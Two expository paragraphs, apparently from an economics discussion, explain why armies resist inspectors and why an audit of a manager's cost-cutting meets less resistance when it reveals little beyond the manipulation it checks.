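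The two armies would have a similar reason to refuse inspectors. Inspectors who watch the troops prepare would also see which units are slow and which roads they use, and that helps an attacker whether the army is strong or weak. Inspection would not make the armies look weaker on average, because their neighbour's estimate of their strength is already right on average, and learning the truth would raise it as often as lower it.

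The problem is smaller when a check on manipulation reveals little else. An auditor could tell investors how much Stein's manager had cut from spending on long-standing clients without naming the clients. The manager would then have no reason to make cuts that cost the firm more than they saved, and competitors would learn little they could use. A check that published the client list would be more thorough, but the manager would have good reason to oppose it.
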